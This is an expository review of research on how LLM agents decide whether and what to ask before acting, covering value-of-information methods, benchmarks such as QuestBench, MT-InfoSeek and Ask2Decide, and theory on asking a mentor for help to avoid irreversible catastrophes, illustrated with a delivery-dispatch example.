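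*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE-Agent, a system that calculates the certainty of a tool call instead of asking the model for probabilities. A tool call is a structured command through which an agent books a flight or moves a file. Its arguments are details such as a date or a folder, and the tool's description often lists the permitted values. The language model drafts several possible calls and marks the arguments it doesn't know. A known argument gets a probability of 1, an unknown one with *k* permitted values gets 1/*k*, and an unknown one with unlimited values gets a tiny fixed number. The certainty of the whole call is the product of these numbers. If a booking lacks only a depot (three options) and a weekday (seven), its certainty is 1/3 × 1/7, or 1/21.

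SAGE-Agent scores a question by first grouping the candidate tool calls by the answer they imply. It adds up the highest certainty in each group, then subtracts the highest certainty overall and a penalty for asking about the same argument again. It stops asking when the best remaining question's score is small compared with the certainty of its leading candidate, or when it reaches its question limit.

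This method is simple and needs no training, but it leaves out much of what makes one question more useful than another. It assigns a 50% probability to each value of a yes-or-no argument, even if the records suggest 2% for one of them. It treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so a mistaken seat preference matters as much as a mistaken date. It also penalizes only repeat questions about an argument, not the first one.

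Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of tasks with 92 tools for documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls completely right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best of four baselines, an ordinary agent that also saw the tool descriptions, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. A method based on entropy got 45.6% right with 3.42 questions. The results with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, were similar. But SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed, about half as many as the baselines asked.

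The third system, REVOIR, comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues and can handle open-ended requests. A language model generates five possible meanings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each of the five meanings, updates the scores, drafts a new response and rates how well that response would serve the user. REVOIR asks the best question only if its expected rating, minus a penalty for the messages, is higher than that of responding immediately.

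It also accounts for users who correct mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher checks every plan before the vans leave and reliably spots a route that won't work. If the agent sends the long route without asking, the dispatcher has to correct it one day in five, whereas asking first interrupts the dispatcher every day. Asking therefore loses most of its advantage, because the agent would learn the same fact anyway.

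Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user. They also tested a nearly identical version that maximized information gain instead of the value of the answer, which makes this the most direct comparison of the two goals. With a small Llama model and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR scored 0.553 out of 1 for correctness and asked 5.6 questions per conversation, while the other version scored 0.536 and asked 9.1. When the simulated user could correct the answer afterwards, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and the other version asked 8.5, with almost equal correctness (0.562 and 0.556).

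The benefit over using no formula was smaller. An ordinary agent using the same Llama model scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions when its answer was final, and REVOIR scored 0.544 with 4.0 at the closest comparable setting. REVOIR did better on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which users have unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of unfamiliar users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR's prompt included examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied 49.5%.

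On CondAmbigQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers with some reasoning switched on scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors from four versions. Covering every meaning works for a trivia question, but the delivery agent has to choose one route for its driver.

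### Where the estimates can fail

The formula depends on the agent's own probabilities. If the true chance of a limit is 20% but the agent puts it at 2%, it will value the question at 0.14, below the 0.5 cost of asking, and won't ask, losing 0.9 a day on average. If the agent doesn't consider the possibility at all, the estimated value is zero. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where a mistake cost ten times as much.

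Some wrong assumptions about the user may do less harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user brush off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR was given no information about this in advance, but it still answered correctly more often than the other methods they compared when the conversation ended with the first answer.

Someone also has to set the cost of a question. Dong and colleagues describe their method as having no parameters to tune, but a person must still decide how many points of plan quality one interruption is worth. They assign every question the same cost and acknowledge that this simplifies the real burden on users. REVOIR penalizes only words beyond a set allowance, so short messages add no penalty, however many there are. None of these costs is based on measurements of how much real users mind being asked, which depends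 on the delay and the interruption as well as the typing.

The calculation usually also needs a list of possible answers. If an agent asks a dispatcher whether the driver must be back by 10:00, the dispatcher might reply, "Yes, but he can do the last two stops afterwards." A calculation that considered only yes and no would have undervalued the question because it would have left out this third plan. REVOIR can simulate free-form replies, but only ones that fit the five meanings it has generated.

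Some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose the long route needs both a driver without a time limit and the large van, which might be in the garage, and each condition holds half the time. The long route then works on one day in four, so the agent's best plan is the split route, worth 7. Asking only about the driver is worth nothing, because even if the driver has no time limit, the long route would work only half the time and average 5, so the agent would still choose the split route. The same is true of asking only about the van. But an agent that learned both facts could use the long route on the days it works and the split route on the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75.

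In the van example, an agent that values one question at a time will never ask the first question, because that question is worth nothing by itself. It would do better to ask about the driver and then, only if the driver is free, about the van. If each question costs 0.2, the expected cost is 0.3 and the expected gain is 0.75. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this short-sightedness as a limitation of REVOIR, and the method of Dong and colleagues also looks only one question ahead. The method of Suri and colleagues can put several arguments into one question, which helps. They also argue that each further question is worth less than the one before, but their proof concerns entropy, not the value of the resulting plan. Here the second question is worth more than the first, at 1.5 once the dispatcher has confirmed that the driver is free.

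The formula is therefore better supported than any current estimate of the value it defines. In planning problems with known rules, an optimization program can calculate exactly how much a missing fact matters. Language models' estimates are rougher, and a rule that used them to decide when to ask gave weak results in one study of question budgets.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

High stakes can make it worth asking about unlikely problems. Suppose that missing the 10:00 limit would lose the firm its main contract, so the value of the long route on a day with a limit falls from 0 to −100. If the chance of a limit is 2%, the long route still has a higher expected value than the split route, 7.8 against 7. But the value of asking rises from 0.14 to 2.14, so a question that costs 0.5 would be worth asking every morning.

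An agent that learns from experience faces a further difficulty, since it can't safely find out which actions are disastrous by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without outside knowledge. Many earlier guarantees hold only if the agent can recover from any error or start again. Others measure only how well the agent does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck with low rewards forever counts as a success.

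*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, examines how much help such an agent needs. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall safety is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe each day has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 days. The researchers define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

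Their first result is that, in the worst case, the agent's regret approaches 1 as the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. This means near-certain catastrophe, even though the mentor would have avoided it completely. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the right action in each is independent of the others. The agent learns nothing about the other regions by asking about one, so if it asks too rarely, it has to guess in most of them.

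The second result gives conditions under which both the regret and the rate of questions can fall toward zero:

- Experience must carry over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the loss of safety can be at most a constant times the distance between the two cases.
- The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a class that the agent knows in advance, and the class must be simple enough to learn. Formally, it needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that don't cluster too heavily in any small region. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of behavior the class can produce.

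Under these conditions, the agent mostly follows a policy it has learned from the mentor. It occasionally asks at random to keep learning. When it is considering an action, it always asks if the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take that action. The total number of questions keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions.

The rate of questions can fall very slowly. Plaut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of questions in *T* steps. If *n* numbers describe each situation, this limit grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million steps is about 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10. An agent might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical system will soon stop asking.

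The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, because an agent that matches a careless mentor has low regret and still causes accidents. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes use has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use AI there.

The 2025 paper extends the second result to settings where actions permanently change what the agent can do next and the agent must earn rewards as well as stay safe. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but acts independently, so the agent's regret includes any loss from ending up in a bad state. Under similar conditions, the average regret per step and the rate of questions both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees of this kind with a mentor required a finite number of states, which an agent could eventually ask about one by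 one.

Both papers are mathematical and include no tests with language models. They support asking for help in unfamiliar, dangerous situations, but they don't quite fit the dispatcher's case. In their models, the mentor's choice depends on a situation that the agent can also see. But two mornings could look identical in the records and still need different routes because of a dentist's appointment that only the dispatcher knows about. The agent couldn't work out from past answers which morning it was facing, so it would have to keep asking.

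## Working out which facts are missing and what to ask first

The delivery agent has to think of a question before weighing whether to ask it. In the calculations above, somebody had already listed the unknown facts. With an ordinary request, an agent has to work out for itself which facts are missing, how many of them it needs and which to ask about first. Researchers have studied this mostly with puzzles, because a program can compute the right questions for a puzzle and compare them with the model's.

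### The smallest set of facts that settles the answer

Like the problem about Janet's eggs, most of these puzzles have variables, constraints that link them, and a target. Researchers call them constraint satisfaction problems. In principle, the agent can list every combination of values that fits the constraints and the known facts. If the target has the same value in every combination, the agent can answer.

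Otherwise it needs a sufficient set of further facts, meaning a set that settles the target whatever the answers are. Huang and colleagues, who built the MT-InfoSeek test suite, call the size of the smallest such set *k*.

Suppose a customer wants a chilled order today. The dispatcher has put it on either the large van or the small van, and it can go out only if that van's cooling works. The agent doesn't know which van has the order, whether the large van's cooling works, or whether the small van's does. That makes eight possible cases, and the order can go out in four of them.

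No two of these facts are sufficient, so *k* is 3. If the agent learns that the order is on the large van and that the small van's cooling works, it still doesn't know whether the large van's cooling works. If it learns that one van's cooling works and the other's doesn't, it still needs to know which van has the order. The driver's name may be just as uncertain, but the agent has no reason to ask for it because it isn't in any of the rules.

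The number *k* applies to a list of questions written in advance. An agent that reads each answer before choosing the next question needs only two here, because it can ask which van has the order and then ask about that van's cooling. If it asks about the large van's cooling first, it needs 2.5 questions on average and sometimes all three. Asking which van has the order is the better first question, but it is less obvious because the answer leaves the chance of delivery at one half.

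### When one question is enough

QuestBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers only problems that can be solved once a single missing fact is known. The model sees the problem and a list of possible questions, and has to choose one that would supply such a fact. The problems include logic puzzles about an imaginary person named Alice, school mathematics in words and in equations, and a planning task with toy blocks.

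In the planning task, a robot has to rearrange blocks without knowing exactly how they start out. Suppose it has to put block B on block A, and block D might be on the table, on B or on C. If D is on B, the robot has to move D first. Otherwise it can pick up B straight away. It should therefore ask whether D is on B. Asking whether D is on C is not enough, because after a "no" D could still be on B.

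A robot can get from any arrangement of blocks to any other, so some plan always exists. Li and colleagues therefore required the shortest plan, which makes the task similar to the dispatcher's case, where the agent has a workable plan but can't tell which plan is best. In some problems the shortest plan is the same whatever the unknown fact is, so the right choice is "No questions needed."

Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025. The best model scores were 49.9% on the logic puzzles, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and 47.3% on planning, from an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. A conventional program that searched up to ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on 7.5% of the planning problems when it answered directly and on 34.0% when prompted to reason first. In the planning task, models tended not to choose "not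 sure" when they had that option.

The mathematics was much easier, with top scores of 94.1% on word problems and 99.3% on equations. Those problems had 3.5 variables on average, compared with about 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning task.

These failures could reflect weak reasoning, so Li and colleagues looked separately at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Counting only those problems raised the experimental Gemini model's planning score from 47.3% to 53.8%. The restriction made no difference in logic, because the model had solved at least one completed version of all 1,150 puzzles. It still chose a right question for only 37.4% of them. But the logic check was lenient, since the answers were true or false and a puzzle could have several completed versions, so a model could pass by luck. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 puzzles but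 almost never chose a right question.

### When several facts are missing

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues extended this approach to problems with up to four missing facts. Their dataset, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems, which yield 9,006 tasks covering logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. In the logic, gene-regulation and medical sets, one problem usually yields several tasks that look identical at the start but have different answers, so a model gains little by always guessing the most likely answer.

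Huang and colleagues first showed models the logic problems and asked how many more facts they would need. The models rarely said that nothing was missing (0.6% of cases). But every problem in this set lacked facts, so the result doesn't show how often models would say that facts were missing from a complete problem.

The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 was right 93.5% of the time with one fact missing, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three.

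Models also struggled to identify the missing facts. When they could choose up to four facts, none picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or more than 20% with three. Telling them how many to choose helped a little. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 22.0% to 34.5% with two facts missing, but GPT-5 fell from 17.5% to 16.5% with three.

This is a strict measure, because one unnecessary fact makes the whole set wrong. When one fact was missing, GPT-5 included it in its set 64.5% of the time but named it alone only 31.0% of the time. Weak reasoning doesn't explain the low scores, and the evidence for this is better than QuestBench's. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved at least 99% of the logic problems when it had all the facts and was set to reason at length, but it picked out a single missing fact only 23.0% of the time.

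In the main test, the model asks for one fact per turn and stops when it is ready to answer. Huang and colleagues mainly measure whether the collected facts determine the answer, which they call final sufficiency. They also record whether the answer is correct. The table shows final sufficiency for five models on the logic problems.

| Model | One fact missing | Two missing | Three missing | Average questions with three missing |
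|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 3.7 |

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this difference. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly 67.5% of the time but had enough information only 40.5% of the time. The answers were yes or no, so a model that knew the answer in 40.5% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would score about 70%.

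GPT-5's results are encouraging for agents that can ask more than once. It could rarely name three missing facts in advance, but it nearly always collected enough of them one at a time. In 81.5% of the tasks with three missing facts, it kept asking questions after it had enough facts. The test did not penalize the extra questions, but a dispatcher would notice them.

Success on one kind of problem didn't guarantee success on another. In the gene problems, each gene is on or off, fixed rules update all the genes at once, and the model has to predict where the network will settle. With four starting values missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information 90.6% of the time and GPT-5 62.8%, although GPT-5 did better on the logic problems.

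The oracle in the logic and gene problems was designed to be unhelpful, which affects how far these results apply. Of the replies consistent with the rules and the hidden answer, it gave the one that left the most possibilities open. Models did better with a cooperative oracle, though their success on the gene problems still fell by 25 to 39 percentage points as the number of missing facts rose from one to four.

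The prompt for these two sets also warned models that they didn't have enough information. Without the warning, the share of logic tasks on which a small Qwen model collected enough facts fell by 14.1 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's result hardly changed. The main results therefore measure how well a model asks questions after being warned that something is missing, and a dispatcher's request wouldn't normally include that warning.

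### Wrong first questions and wrong order

A poor first question did surprisingly little harm in logic tasks. Huang and colleagues compared tasks in which a model's first question was about a needed fact with tasks in which only its second was. The share of tasks in which the model ended up with enough information differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models, and by no more than 10 for all 14.

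This comparison slightly favors the slow starters because it includes them only if their second question was good, while it includes the others whatever they asked second. Still, other results also suggest that persistence matters more than a perfect start. With one fact missing, models that asked better questions in the first three turns tended to collect enough information, with a correlation of 0.60. With three missing, that correlation disappeared, but collecting enough information had a correlation of 0.66 with the total number of turns.

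Order matters more in the medical problems, where one finding determines which question makes sense next. Huang and colleagues give the example of a patient with pain in the upper limb. The next question is whether the fingers change color in the cold if the pain is worst in the hand, or about redness if it is worst in the forearm.

When three findings were missing, GPT-5-mini gave the right recommendation in 82.0% of the 61 cases where it collected all three in the guideline's order, and in 61.7% of the 60 cases where it collected all three in a different order.

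Models give wrong recommendations more often when they ask questions in the wrong order, even though the same three findings lead to the same recommendation in any order. Models may use findings less well when they arrive out of order. Or a model may ask in the wrong order because it hasn't learned the guideline, in which case it would probably get the recommendation wrong anyway. When Huang and colleagues put all 59 decision trees in the prompt, GPT-5-mini was right 97.9% of the time when it asked in the correct order and 93.3% when it asked in the wrong order. That small gap favors the second explanation, although only 15 cases were in the wrong order.

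### One at a time or all at once

An agent with four questions can send them in one message or ask them one by one. Huang and colleagues tested both approaches on the logic and gene problems by varying the number of turns and the number of questions allowed per turn. Models generally collected enough information more often when they had more turns. For the same total number of questions, they also often did better with more turns than with more questions per turn.

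In the chilled order example, an agent that can ask only two questions and sends both at once can answer in at most half the cases. If it asks about both cooling systems, for instance, it can answer only when both work or both have failed. If it first asks which van has the order, then waits for the reply before asking about that van's cooling system, it can always answer.

Huang and colleagues repeated the gene experiment with four models and two less obstructive oracles. Success rose with the turn budget in 54 of the 64 trends they fitted. Most exceptions came from tasks where the model had to predict the final state of a single gene.

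On the mathematics problems, by contrast, several models did well when they could request every missing quantity in one turn but stopped too early when they could ask for only one at a time. On the simpler of the two mathematics sets, gpt-oss-120B at medium reasoning effort collected enough information 99.9% of the time when one quantity was missing. When four were missing, it asked 2.4 questions on average, collected enough information 60.1% of the time and answered correctly 31.8% of the time. On the harder set, Qwen3-30B asked only 1.1 questions on average when it needed four quantities. GPT-5-mini, however, collected enough information at least 99.8% of the time on both sets.

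The difference probably comes from the structure of the problems. A sum needs all its missing quantities whatever their values are, so the first answer doesn't help the model choose the second question. Asking questions one at a time therefore has no advantage, and every extra turn is another chance to stop too soon.

Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent early stopping on logic problems with three missing facts by rejecting any answer given before the third question. This raised Qwen3-30B's rate of final sufficiency from 27.5% to 53.2% and a smaller Qwen model's from 56.0% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini and a small gpt-oss model improved by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. So some models can ask useful further questions but don't do so unprompted. However, this method requires knowing how many facts are missing, which an agent handling a real request wouldn't know.

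Conversation between two models doesn't always help either. In *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), models played cooperative games with private information, with a fixed amount of text split over different numbers of turns. In many cases they did no better when they talked back and forth than when one summarized what it knew and the other acted immediately. This is consistent with the results on logic and gene problems, where the oracle volunteered nothing. If the dispatcher can write down everything relevant in one message, a long exchange may add little.

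It makes sense for a delivery agent to ask its questions in one message if it needs all the answers, and to wait for a reply if that reply determines what to ask next. The oracle answered instantly, but a dispatcher might take twenty minutes to answer each message, which strengthens the case for a single message.

### Choosing the question that narrows things down most

For a real request, the agent has to write its own questions and then choose among them. It often chooses by information gain, although that measure ignores whether an answer would change the plan. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by Lindley and describes its use in choosing experiments.

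Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suggest that models are better at producing solutions than at thinking of good questions. Their method therefore has the model draft several solutions that fit the request, and then several possible questions. It works out which answer each draft implies for each question, and the agent asks the question whose answers divide the drafts most evenly.

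Suppose a user wants a program that removes duplicates from a list of names, and the agent drafts 20 versions. Ten keep the names in their original order and ten sort them alphabetically. Two of the 20 also treat "Ann" and "ANN" as the same name. The score of a question is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of drafts that give a particular answer and the sum runs over the different answers. Asking about the order splits the drafts 10 to 10 and scores 1 bit. Asking about capital letters splits them 18 to 2 and scores 0.47 bits. If every draft is equally likely and implies one definite answer, this score is exactly the information gain.

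A question with four equally common answers would score 2 bits, so open questions can be more informative than yes-or-no questions. At the extreme, the agent could show the user all 20 programs and ask which one is right. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that this would be a lot of work for the user and prefer questions with a few possible answers.

They tested the method on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions with 15 animals, and on programming problems where the agent could ask about four test cases. In the programming test, the computer ran each draft program to get its answer, so the scores contained almost no error. In both tests, the method beat simply asking the model for a good question. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and both are now old, so current models may gain less. The method doesn't determine whether a request is ambiguous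 or when to stop asking.

In the animal game, the method worked much better when it treated all the drafts as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities. Those probabilities reflect what people usually want, which may differ from what a particular user wants.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models often put too much confidence in a few possibilities. Even GPT-4o kept suggesting candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and did so more as the conversation grew longer. The paper's system therefore asks the model for a varied list of candidates, checks each against every earlier answer, discards those that don't fit and gives the rest equal weight.

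BED-LLM also allows for questions that have no clear answer. It calculates information gain as

uncertainty about the reply − average uncertainty about the reply if the agent already knew the truth

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent has to identify a famous person. "Is this person European?" has a gain of 0.80, because the candidates are evenly split and the answer for each is fairly clear. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a gain of only 0.01. The reply is almost as hard to predict, but knowing who the person is would barely make it easier. Scoring questions only by how unpredictable the reply is would rate the two almost equally.

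In Twenty Questions tests, BED-LLM identified the target 37.4 percentage points more often on average than a model that simply wrote its own questions. It more than doubled the success rate in over half the setups and never lowered it. It also improved film recommendations, including when a different model played the user.

In both methods, the agent generates and checks many candidates before each question, so it uses more computation to ask fewer questions. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a person is answering. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder choice in a version of Battleship, where the player must choose between asking about the hidden ships and firing at them.

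Choosing the most informative question each time can still lead to a poor sequence. In the chilled-order example, the agent learns nothing about whether the order can go out just by asking which van has it, so that question has an information gain of zero. Asking about the large van's cooling gains 0.19 bits. An agent that looks only one question ahead will therefore ask about the cooling first and need 2.5 questions on average instead of two. Value-of-information methods that look one question ahead have the same weakness.

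The agent also has to make good use of the answers. Huang and colleagues measured the information gain of the questions that models asked in Twenty Questions. In one set of games, a small Qwen model and Gemini 3 Flash asked almost equally informative questions, but Qwen identified the target 21% of the time and Gemini 30%. Stronger models also named the target more reliably when they were all given the same finished conversation.

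GPT-5 had the best result in these games, identifying 54% of a set of common animals, places, foods and objects within 20 turns. Nine yes-or-no questions would be enough to single out any of the 405 candidates that Huang and colleagues used to score the questions, if each question split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, although the models never saw that list. Most models quickly worked out what kind of thing they were looking for, but were much slower to tell the last few similar candidates apart.

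## Whether agents ask about the facts that change the plan

Ask2Decide, which Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether agents ask about the facts that would change a plan. These questions are harder to judge than questions in a logic puzzle, where a program can check whether the question was the right one. A fact can be missing from the records and easy to ask about, and still make no difference to the plan. Ask2Decide uses an optimization solver to calculate how much each missing fact matters.

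### How a task works

Each of the 43 tasks has an agent, an operator and a judge. The agent receives a short request and the organization's records, and it can ask questions, run a solver and submit plans. The operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few notes about the day that are missing from the records. Each note is one sentence about one object, such as a vehicle. The judge is a program that scores every plan under the true conditions and never shows the agent the score.

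The operator answers only questions about specific objects, within the 15-message limit. The instructions warn the agent that its first plan counts and that it should ask before planning. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

The judge gives each plan a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best, so a plan with routes 20% longer than necessary has a loss of 0.2.

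Of the 43 tasks, 24 are the size of textbook problems. In the easiest, the agent only has to pick from six or seven plans in the records. The other 19 are larger, with many named flights, ships, jobs or clients.

### How much a missing fact can matter

To value a fact, the solver compares two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without it. An agent that hasn't asked has to choose a single plan for both. The regret of a fact *h* is the loss that the safest plan could still incur:

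regret(*h*) = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* without *h*, loss of *x* with *h*}

The solver takes the worse of each plan's two losses, then finds the plan where that loss is smallest. The result is called minimax regret, which Tang and colleagues credit to a 1951 paper by Savage.

In the delivery example, the long route has a loss of 1 if the driver must be back by 10:00, because the driver could not finish it in time. The split route has a loss of 0 in that case and 0.3 if there is no limit, because it is then worth 7 and the best plan is worth 10. So the split route is the safest plan, and the regret of not knowing about the limit is 0.3.

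The regret figure is the same whether the chance of a limit is 2% or 50%, because regret doesn't depend on probabilities. The value of information rose from 0.14 at 2% to 1.5 at 50%. Regret measures how badly things could go without the fact, so it isn't enough to decide whether a question is worth an interruption.

Regret also differs from the amount of money at stake. In a candy-blending task, the best possible profit is $2,800 at today's prices. With the old price of glucose syrup it would be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same, so asking about that price would not improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the blend, and its regret is 0.093 when the agent knows everything else.

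Regret depends on what else the agent knows, so the solver calculates it twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that also knows every other hidden fact. The two figures can be very different. One task is to plan the shortest door-to-door rides with two vehicles, and the operator has five notes, including these three.

| Hidden fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
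|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Because these facts only rule out plans, the regret of each is the proportion by which it lengthens the shortest possible routes, up to a maximum of 1. Vehicle 1's early return therefore makes the shortest routes 35.3% longer if nothing else has changed, but only 0.7% longer if all the other facts hold, probably because those facts already force vehicle 1 onto a shorter route.

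The ride limit matters only in combination with the other facts. With the records alone, at least one of the shortest plans already keeps every ride within 25 minutes, so the limit adds nothing. Once the other facts have changed the routes, the limit adds 14.1%. An agent that tested each possible fact separately against the records would find no reason to ask about ride times. Likewise, neither of the earlier questions, about the driver and the large van, was worth asking by itself.

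### Facts that sound just as important

Tang and colleagues call the note about vehicle 2 a twin. It has the same form as the note about vehicle 1, but the best plan is the same whether or not it is true. Of the benchmark's 235 hidden facts, 95 are twins. Of the other 140, 131 change the best plan when the agent knows everything else.

Twins show whether an agent chooses its questions or asks about everything. An agent that asks about every vehicle will learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate. One that studies its draft plan might notice that vehicle 2 finishes early anyway and ask only about vehicle 1.

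This control is clever but somewhat unfair to the agent. Before asking, the agent can't know that vehicle 2's new deadline is 10:40. It might have been 9:00, which could have changed the routes. The regret usually compares only the recorded value with the true one, so it leaves out the other answers the agent might have received. Even an ideal agent would sometimes ask about twins, so a low rate of learning relevant facts is better evidence that an agent asks poorly than a small gap between relevant facts and twins.

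### What the agents found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator whose replies they based on people's. They also ran each model with every hidden fact provided at the start. In the table, "unworkable" means nobody could carry out the plan under the true conditions.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans unworkable | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss of first plan | Loss with full information |
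|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

With full information, only 5 to 28% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 58 to 98% when facts were missing. The models could mostly solve the problems when they had all the facts, and their average loss was then almost zero on the easy and medium tasks.

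Agents could also get the facts by asking. In a separate check, a scripted agent that asked about every note in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. But the script was given the objects that had notes, whereas the models had to work out which ones did.

The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52% of the relevant facts and 32 to 41% of the twins. They learned some of these without asking, because the operator sometimes volunteered a fact. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures fall to 39% and 27% if only the facts it asked about are counted. Its lead is also uncertain because there were so few tasks. Including volunteered facts, its 95% intervals are 42 to 63% for relevant facts and 30 to 53% for twins.

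An agent that learns half of the relevant facts can still make bad plans for most tasks, because missing one fact can ruin a plan. A task has about three relevant facts on average. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of learning each of three facts, it would learn all three in only one task out of eight.

On 17 of the larger tasks, the preference for relevant facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. These tasks have about six hidden facts each, so many of its questions must have been about objects that had no note. The tasks were also difficult for reasons other than missing information, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 on them even when it had all the information.

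The rule that questions must be specific probably makes the larger tasks harder than similar work in an office. A dispatcher who is asked "Has anything changed since yesterday?" might well mention a broken truck. In Ask2Decide, that question gets no useful answer, so the agent has to guess which of many trucks, flights or clients to ask about. The results therefore measure how well agents search for facts one object at a time, which is only part of asking good questions.

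Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work, and they ran each model once per task. Three of the four are "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to faster, cheaper versions, so larger models might do better.

### What a rejected plan repairs

Feedback lowered every model's average loss. The averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 before feedback and from 0.42 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. Most of the improvement came on the smaller tasks, those rated easy or medium, where the three models that asked regularly finished with average losses of 0.13 or less. On the 17 larger tasks, all four models still had losses of at least 0.77.

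The models differed greatly in how they asked questions, but their final plans don't show how much. GPT-6.1 Sol started well ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a loss of 0.60 against 0.82, but they finished at 0.42 and 0.45. At the end, 51% of DeepSeek's plans were optimal, compared with 49% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of unworkable plans still fell from 98% to 58%.

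An agent whose plan is rejected learns that its information is wrong, and often which part of the plan failed. It can then repair the plan without having thought of the right question. This works in Ask2Decide because the operator can check each plan before anyone acts on it. If the dispatcher sends out the vans without checking the plan, the agent gets no clue. A benchmark that scores only the final plan would reward an agent for corrections prompted by a check that many users won't make.

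### How people answered

Tang and colleagues recruited 19 people to see how they would play the operator. The participants completed 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks and wrote 321 replies, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent in every session. They weren't dispatchers or nurse managers, so the app gave them the notes, showed them whether each plan would work and offered optional hints about which note a question concerned.

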